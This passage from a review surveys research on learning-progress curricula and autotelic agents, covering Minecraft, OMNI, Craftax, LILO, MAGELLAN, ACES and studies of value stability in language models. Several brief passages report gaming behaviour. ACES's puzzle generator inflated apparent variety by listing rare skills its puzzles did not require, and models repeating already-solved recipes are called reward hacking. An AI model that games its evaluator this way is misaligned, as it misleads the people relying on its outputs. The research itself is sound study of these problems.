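An agent that has never obtained an item shows no progress on it, so the researchers added a bonus for picking up any item on the list, whatever the current goal. The bonus halved with each additional copy of the same item. With a fixed bonus, the agent could earn reward by gathering easy items instead of pursuing a hard goal. The dynamic version gave the bonus only for items that the agent obtained less than 10% of the time when asked for them.

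| How the curriculum chose goals | Bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | Fixed | 43 |
| At random | Dynamic | About 70 |
| By improvement only | Dynamic | 79, with cycles of forgetting |
| By absolute learning progress | Dynamic | 82 |

The cycles arose because similar items improve together. If the agent gets better at finding saplings, a rule that counts only improvement makes it look for saplings more often. It then spends more time on the surface and gets better at other surface items, so it practices those more too. Meanwhile it forgets how to obtain underground items, and the rule doesn't count this loss. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the total drops sharply. The total recovers after another 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, when the agent starts to improve underground again. A rule based on absolute progress responds as soon as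 success starts to fall.

The bonuses added about 53 items over the first row, and absolute learning progress added another 12. No agent used learning progress without a bonus, so the study doesn't show what it achieves alone. The researchers ran each condition once, for 21 days on 32 graphics processors, although they reported little variation between runs. They published the study as "partial work" and did not compare their curriculum with other automatic methods. The evidence for using the absolute value is stronger, because the forgetting recurred within a single run and has a clear explanation.

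Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI credit the idea of learning progress as a form of curiosity to Schmidhuber, Oudeyer's 2007 paper and a 2020 paper by Kim and colleagues. They credit its use in choosing tasks to Graves, Matiisen and Portelas. Their curriculum therefore draws on both Oudeyer's early work and ALP-GMM, his students' method for training simulated walkers.

### Success thresholds and regret

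Many other curricula prioritize tasks of medium difficulty, such as those with a success rate between 10% and 90%. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that luck can keep a task in this range forever. For example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can't rise above 20% however well it learns, and the curriculum will keep selecting the task.

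Regret, another common measure, is meant to show how much the agent still has to learn. It is the agent's best score on a task minus its average score. If a task gives 100 points on a random half of attempts and nothing on the rest, regret stays at 50 even after the agent has learned everything it can.

Learning progress falls to zero in both examples if the algorithm averages over enough attempts to cancel out luck. But all three rules work poorly on tasks at which the agent has never succeeded, because they can't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent can almost do.

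### OMNI and tasks not worth learning

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) objected in *OMNI* that learning progress measures only whether an agent can learn a task, so an agent in a kitchen could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways. Jeff Clune worked on both this paper and the Minecraft study, and OMNI extends that study's curriculum. OMNI first weights tasks by learning progress. A language model is then given the tasks the agent does well and predicts which others people would find interesting. OMNI divides the weight of tasks predicted to be boring by 1,000.

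The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 of the game's tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table shows the median number of tasks, across ten runs, that the agent learned to do at least 20% of the time.

| How the curriculum chose tasks | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
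|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 |

One could object that the researchers built the problem into the test. Of the 105 tasks that were not impossible by design, 90 were boring, so a method that ignored interest was bound to spend much of its time on them. The proportions are artificial, but a rich environment does contain endless variations of this kind, and learning progress treats each as a separate task, even if two descriptions mean the same thing. In another version of the test, the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. In the main test, OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than learning progress alone did, roughly 68 compared with 46, although it rarely practised them, so skills from the interesting tasks must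 have carried over.

The other reply is that OMNI still depends on learning progress to filter out tasks that are too easy or too hard. Choosing tasks by learning progress instead of at random added 51 tasks, and the language model added 27 more. The main comparison had no agent that used the language model's judgement without learning progress. The results therefore support adding a judgement of interest to learning progress, but not replacing learning progress with one.

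The language model did almost as well as an oracle that knew which tasks the researchers considered interesting. This shows that it recognised their categories, which is easier than spotting an unfamiliar task that will prove useful later. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop flaws once an algorithm optimises for it, and suggest correcting it with human feedback. They cite several Flowers papers and thank Colas for discussions.

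### When only one distant goal matters

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) found another limit. They tested absolute learning progress on 256 goals in Craftax, another game of gathering and crafting. When all goals mattered equally, it did better than both choosing goals at random and preferring goals of medium difficulty. The tests of CURIOUS had not included the comparison with medium difficulty.

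When only one hard goal mattered, learning progress almost completely failed on three of the four tested. The agent learned to defeat a skeleton, but after about 1.5 billion steps it reached the dungeon in only 2% of attempts and never placed a furnace or collected 64 pieces of wood.

Pappalardo and colleagues explain that choosing the task with the fastest progress is short-sighted because it ignores how practising one task affects others, both now and later. Even with perfect estimates of progress, this rule is guaranteed to be best only if all tasks matter equally, practising one does not affect performance on the others, and practising one does not make later learning easier. But a curriculum is useful mainly because easier tasks prepare the learner for harder ones.

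Before training, they asked a language model which goals would help with which others to estimate these effects. Their method multiplies the agent's progress on a goal by a score that includes the value of the goals it leads to, so progress towards 32 pieces of wood also counts as preparation for 64. The agent also spends some practice on goals it has never achieved but now seems ready for. Success rose to 44% for the dungeon, 17% for the wood and 79% for the furnace.

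The plain version was severely handicapped in these tests because it gave weight only to progress on the target, so it practised all the other goals equally until the target improved. Results also varied widely between the five runs. Some of the benefit remained when the researchers shuffled the language model's links at random, partly because the shuffled links still happened to favour useful preparatory goals in the successful runs.

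When all 256 goals were equally important, an ordinary agent reached about the same level with or without the language model. The language model helped more when the agent could reuse learned skills as subroutines. Average success was then 31.3% with the language model added, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone.

### Current laboratory work and language models

Learning progress remains a standard option in research on open-endedness, the study of systems that keep producing new skills or artefacts, but researchers often cite it without using it. For example, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) cites four Flowers papers on learning progress as an alternative to choosing goals by difficulty, but leaves tests of its own variant to future work.

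There is less evidence that large companies use learning progress in their current systems. Pappalardo and colleagues list SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for virtual worlds, among systems in which a language model invents tasks using estimates of the agent's competence or learning progress. They don't specify which estimate SIMA 2 uses.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Meta and several universities in which programs rewrite themselves, including the part that does the rewriting. The system keeps an archive of past versions and repeatedly picks one to modify. It is more likely to pick a version that performs well, and less likely to pick one that already has many working descendants. It does not use learning progress to choose. The paper cites ACES, the Flowers team's generator of programming puzzles, only in a list of related work on producing diverse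 results, and does not use its methods.

Choosing tasks has also become urgent in training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes several attempts at a question, and training favours the answers that score above the average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no answer scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, therefore select questions by learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's current success rate. With eight attempts, a question the model gets right four times scores 0.25, one it gets right once scores 0.11, and one it always or never gets right scores zero. They took the measure from earlier work on medium-difficulty goals and training environments. Its aim is similar to that of learning progress, but the method is separate, because learnability depends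 on the current level of success rather than its change.

Foster and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that the most a model can gain from one training update rises in proportion to learnability. In five set-ups with small models and mathematics questions, their method matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and its final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. However, a model that had already been trained extensively barely improved, even though many questions still scored high on learnability.

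Foster and colleagues acknowledge that a question about the result of a coin toss would also score highly. This is the noisy TV problem that learning progress was meant to solve. It matters less in mathematics, where questions have fixed answers. Their measure also doesn't assess whether a question is worth learning, which is the objection raised in OMNI.

Other developers use similarly simple rules. Foster and colleagues report that DAPO, a training system, drops questions on which all attempts succeed or all fail. Kimi k1.5, a Chinese language model, was trained on questions in proportion to how often it failed them, and Meta's Llama 4 was trained on increasingly difficult questions. A likely reason is convenience, since learnability requires only a few current attempts at a question, whereas learning progress requires results from the same question at different times. In one LILO experiment,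 the model went through its 12,000 questions only about eight times during training.

Some newer work tries to estimate improvement more directly. *Actor-Curator* (2026) treats choosing training problems for language models as a bandit problem, aiming to improve the model's overall performance. This is closer to Graves and colleagues' approach than a fixed preference for medium-difficulty problems is.

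### In schools

The Flowers team has also applied learning progress to human pupils. Benjamin Clément, Didier Roy, Oudeyer and Lopes published *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* in 2015, two years before the DeepMind and OpenAI papers. Their algorithm, ZPDES, takes its name partly from Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks a child can manage with some help. It treats exercises as slot machines and a pupil's recent progress as the payout. Matiisen and colleagues cite this work as a successful use of learning progress to teach primary school pupils.

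Estimating progress is harder with a child than with a neural network, because a child may attempt an exercise only a few times.

According to Oudeyer, educational software in more than 70,000 French classrooms now uses adaptive algorithms from his work with colleagues. He names AdaptivMaths and MIA Seconde as examples but does not say which algorithms each uses. The figure indicates wide adoption but does not measure how often pupils use the software or how much they learn from it.

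## The team's work on language models, 2022 to 2026

IMAGINE, the agent that invented goals by swapping words, had to learn the meaning of every word from scratch. A large language model starts with much more knowledge because it has learned to predict human-written text, which contains a great deal about keys, doors, lions and water. The Flowers team first used such models as agents that act and set goals. Later it also studied the models themselves, including whether the values they express stay the same from one conversation to the next.

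### Carta and a language model that learns by acting

A language model can describe how to unlock a door and still fail to reach the key, because it wasn't trained to move through an environment. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) therefore trained one by trial and error. Their method, GLAM, gives the model a text description of a simulated room, a goal and a list of possible actions. It then calculates the probability the model assigns to each action, such as "turn left" or "pick up", as a continuation of that text, and samples an action from these probabilities. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the successful actions more probable.

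The model was Flan-T5, which has 780 million parameters and is very small by current standards. After 250,000 steps of practice on tasks such as fetching objects and unlocking doors, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. A version without most of the earlier training on text still succeeded in less than 20% of attempts after 1.5 million steps.

The agent's learning was partly tied to exact wording. Success fell by only 13% when Carta and colleagues gave the objects invented names such as "faze dax", but by 87% when they replaced the actions with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". In French, the agent was worse at walking to an object than an agent that acted at random.

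### MAGELLAN and progress on thousands of goals

GLAM's agent practised whatever task it received. Choosing goals by learning progress becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts, an agent that spread its practice evenly would try each goal only 20 times. Testing every goal separately would take 25,000 attempts each time. Earlier systems avoided this problem by sorting goals into groups and measuring progress for each group, but a person usually had to define the groups when goals were expressed in language.

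Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained the agent to predict its own success from the meaning of a goal:

1. A second copy of the agent's language model reads the goal and a description of the scene, and converts them into a list of numbers. A small network turns these numbers into a predicted probability of success.
2. The method regularly adjusts both parts to fit the agent's recent successes and failures. Goals with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a success at one also raises the prediction for the others.
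3. The method keeps older versions of the predictor. For a goal *g*, it estimates absolute learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and the one from *N* updates ago:

$$ALP(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

4. The agent picks goals with probability proportional to this estimate. It also makes some random choices, which fall from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

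If the current predictor gives the agent a 35% chance of growing a lion and the older one gave it 10%, the estimated progress is 25 percentage points, even if the agent has only practised growing other carnivores.

The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a text-only version of IMAGINE's world. A goal combines an instruction with a set of objects, and most combinations are impossible. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion without water, because it needs water to get plants. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, about 20,000 were impossible and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore.

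Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four older ways of measuring progress. Two ran extra tests and two used only the results of practice. In each pair, one method measured every goal separately and the other used groups defined by the researchers, including one for all the impossible goals. MAGELLAN estimated the agent's abilities about as accurately as the methods that used groups, without extra tests. The older method that tested groups ran 2,048 tests per group after every 1,000 practice attempts.

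The separate tests required too many resources for full training runs, so the researchers trained agents with MAGELLAN, with the two methods based on practice results, and with random choice. Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal without being given ready-made groups of goals. Agents that measured each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores.

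The table shows each method's average error in predicting success on goals that were not in the training set. An error of 0.05 means the prediction was off by five percentage points.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Ready-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

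The perfect score in the last row is misleading. The method that measured goals separately assigns zero success to any untried goal, which was correct for growing carnivores only because its agents never learned to do it.

Agents with ready-made groups of goals still learned faster than those with MAGELLAN. When exploring, they picked a group at random, so they wasted about one attempt in five on impossible goals. Agents with MAGELLAN picked from all the goals and wasted four in five. Like earlier versions of learning progress, MAGELLAN also depends on a lucky first success.

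MAGELLAN should be less sensitive to luck than ALP-GMM, the team's earlier teacher for walking robots, because it compares two estimated probabilities instead of two single scores. Little-Zoo has no randomness, so the experiments did not test this. Little-Zoo also suits MAGELLAN because goals with similar meanings require similar skills. In mathematics, changing one word can turn an easy problem into a very hard one, and the predictor would have to learn such exceptions from experience.

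### ACES and goals for a puzzle writer

The team also used language models to invent programming puzzles. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) described one method, ACES, in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*. ACES keeps an archive of Python puzzles, sorted by which of 20 skills, such as recursion and geometry, each puzzle requires. In each round it picks a random combination of skills as its goal, often one for which it has no puzzle yet. It then shows a language model three puzzles with the closest skill combinations in the archive, preferably hard ones, and asks for new puzzles that require the goal combination.

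A second model then makes 50 attempts to solve each new puzzle. ACES discards puzzles that the solver never solves and scores the rest by the percentage of attempts that fail, so a puzzle solved five times out of 50 has a difficulty of 90. Another model labels the skills involved, and ACES adds the puzzle to the archive, where it can serve as an example in later rounds.

Pourcel and colleagues call ACES autotelic because it sets itself a target before each attempt. Methods that are otherwise similar but change an existing puzzle without a target filled far fewer parts of the archive. ACES is autotelic only in a limited sense, because people chose the 20 skills, the language model's weights never change, and the system learns only by collecting better examples. It does not use learning progress, although Pourcel and colleagues suggest that a later version could generate the problems on which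 a learner is improving fastest.

The puzzles were hard for other models as well as for the solver. Eleven language models had an average success rate of 19% on them, compared with 60% on an established set of programming problems. However, a hard puzzle is not necessarily a good one. Pourcel and colleagues note that a puzzle could score 98 by accepting answers at random one time in 50, which is a version of the noisy TV problem, but they did not see this happen.

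In early experiments, the generator made its puzzles seem more varied than they were. It wrote simple puzzles but listed rare skills in their descriptions, and the labelling model relied on those descriptions. The mislabelled puzzles then became examples for later rounds, which spread the problem. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such puzzles filled most of the archive in a run that started with only three puzzles. To fix this, the team had the descriptions written separately, without any mention of the target skills. The labels remained imperfect. When the researchers labelled 60 puzzles themselves, about 71% of the skills the model had assigned matched theirs.

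### Kovač and the stability of values

Grgur Kovač, another member of the team, studied whether the values language models express change with the conversation. Psychologists assume that a chat about chess will not alter a person's answers to a questionnaire about values. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested whether this holds for 21 models.

They used a standard 40-item questionnaire that measures ten values, including tradition, power, benevolence and security. In most tests they told the model to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people. A second copy of the model played a user and started a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After a few messages, the first copy answered the questionnaire.

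Kovač and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the degree to which characters keep the same order when compared with each other on a value, for example whether Gandalf values tradition more than another character does both after a chat about chess and after a joke. Ipsative stability is the degree to which a single character's values keep the same order, for example whether Gandalf puts tradition above benevolence in both conversations. Both are correlations, so 1 means that the order stays the same and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

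The most stable model, Mixtral, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 with the fictional characters and 0.50 with the real people. A study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found a higher stability, 0.66, even though people should change more over eight years than a chatbot does when the topic changes.

Without a character to play, Mixtral was much steadier, with an ipsative stability of 0.84. This difference explains why the fictional characters drifted towards the same set of values in longer conversations. As the number of messages rose from 3 to 43, rank-order stability among the characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while each character's own order of values stayed about as consistent as before. This drift is a problem for researchers who use a model to simulate a population, but it could be an advantage in an assistant that is supposed to keep its values whatever role a user gives it.

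The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still usable, and the team later published a leaderboard based on it. A questionnaire is also only a rough guide to behaviour. When the simulated characters decided how many coins to give a beggar, even the strongest correlation between their benevolence scores and their donations was below 0.3.

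### Text that passes through many models

Small changes can also build up when one model's output becomes another's input. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used six models to pass 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model rephrased the text, continued it or wrote a new one based on it. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

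They then looked for attractors, values towards which texts move wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value at the end of a chain from the value at the start:

$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

The attractor is at *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose *I* = 8 and *s* = 0.2 for difficulty, measured roughly in years of schooling. The attractor is then at 10 years, with a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 20 ends at 12, and one that starts at 5 ends at 9.

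Attraction was strongest when the instructions left the most freedom, as in continuing a text, and weakest for rephrasing. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3's after a single step but clearly more toxic after nine, so a test of single answers would have led to choosing the more toxic model for a long chain. The straight line is a simplification because it allows only one attractor, while Llama 3's texts split into a positive and a negative group.

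Models may also learn from each other's text, because developers train them on data from the internet. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) simulated this over 20 generations. In each generation, they trained a new small model on posts from a pool of human and generated text, then added that model's posts and more human posts to the pool. On one set of Twitter posts, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was generated. Both fell further as that share rose to about half, but larger shares made little further difference.

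The losses also depended on the human text. Across 800 groups of posts, a more varied vocabulary led to larger losses of both quality and variety, while high-quality posts led to smaller ones. Posts on more varied subjects helped preserve quality. A model's output for one website depended mainly on the human posts from that site, even when the model was trained on a mix of sites. In a separate test, the political leaning of the human posts determined whether a model's initial bias grew, shrank or reversed. The models had one to two billion parameters and were trained on short texts, so the effects may differ in size for large commercial models.

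### How people and models choose goals

Systems such as OMNI use a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting. This assumes that models choose goals roughly as people do. Molinaro, August and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon tested this assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), using the potion game from Molinaro's earlier work with Colas and Oudeyer. They compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, with the 175 people who had played the game. Each model played 50 times.

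In the game, players choose which recipes to work out and then take a surprise test on all six potions. People succeeded on 40% of turns while learning and 64% in the test. They chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time and repeated their previous choice 54% of the time, but spread their turns fairly evenly over the six potions.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to keep making a potion they had already worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choices and was nearly perfect in the test, but its 50 runs varied much less than 50 people would. Unlike people, most of the models also favoured potions because of their place in the list.

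Asking three of the models to reason step by step improved their scores, but GPT-5 and Qwen3 still chose goals in much the same way. Telling models to act like the human participants had little effect. Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition reward hacking. That seems harsh, since nobody had told the models to learn every recipe, but many of the people tried to without being told. The study shows that a model's own choices are a poor substitute for a person's, at least for models that are now about a year old. It does not show that models are poor judges of what is interesting, because the researchers did not ask them to judge that.

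### Does an engineered signal spoil the idea?

Newer models can also find things to do without any measure of progress. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The agents stacked blocks, invented sports, spelled out names and tested how thrown objects move. They also kept notes, which helped them later. When asked to build towers of five blocks, 8 of the 13 built more than two towers, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers.

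Cloos and colleagues contrast this with curiosity-driven and autotelic systems, including Oudeyer's, in which "an engineered signal or generator still defines developmental progress". An agent's learning is less self-directed than it looks if a researcher has decided what counts as progress.

The introduction to MAGELLAN gives the team's best published reply. Gaven and colleagues point out that people also face more goals than they could explore, and have built-in signals, including learning progress, that help them choose. A child did not design its own curiosity, yet we still say that it chooses what to play. The signal also does not determine what to learn, since a learner that follows progress might take up juggling or algebra, depending on what it is getting better at.

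This is a good answer to the objection that any built-in signal rules out autonomy. It does not show that learning progress is the right signal, and the evidence that people follow learning progress is modest. It also does not address where the goals come from, and in MAGELLAN the researchers supplied them.

The island agents also involved some engineering, since a text file described them as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without the file, but the 13 whose learning they tested all had it. The underlying model matters too. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a much smaller model set its own tasks, and it produced a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking prime and square numbers. It repeated tasks when it had not recorded them. A measure of progress would have directed it away from programs it could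 already write. Cloos and colleagues suggest using research on intrinsic motivation to make agents more playful, so the two approaches may be combined.

### Searching for failures before release

The team now plans to use autotelic search to test large models. A 2026 Inria call for doctoral candidates to work with Oudeyer, *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models*, proposes extending ACES from programming puzzles to many kinds of ability and weakness. The system would choose a type of problem, generate new tests of that type, and keep the informative ones as examples for the next round. It would also learn which types are most worth exploring. A language model would then sort the failures into categories and write a report. The tests would change as models improve, whereas fixed tests become too easy or end up in training data.

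The project has so far published its aims but no results. ACES suggests that a system that rewards variety may produce tests that only look varied, and that it can search only among the types of problem its categories describe. A long list of failures would be useful to a developer, but the system could also find no failures in a model that is unsafe.

Open-ended systems have no fixed list of tasks, so developers can't check in advance everything a system might learn to do. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that such systems carry risks that systems built for set tasks do not. It calls for oversight by people and machines, continuous safety tests, and guidelines that develop along with the system. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is more positive about the technology but also argues that safety work must proceed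 alongside it, because the solutions may depend on how a system is designed. Cloos and colleagues propose letting agents play only in closed environments with extra monitoring.

Inria's project could supply some of the continuous testing these authors want, but it would itself be an open-ended search. Pourcel and colleagues acknowledge that methods like ACES could discover harmful programs as well as help find weaknesses in existing systems. They add that the search needs a lot of feedback on its attempts, which would either limit misuse or make it easier to detect.
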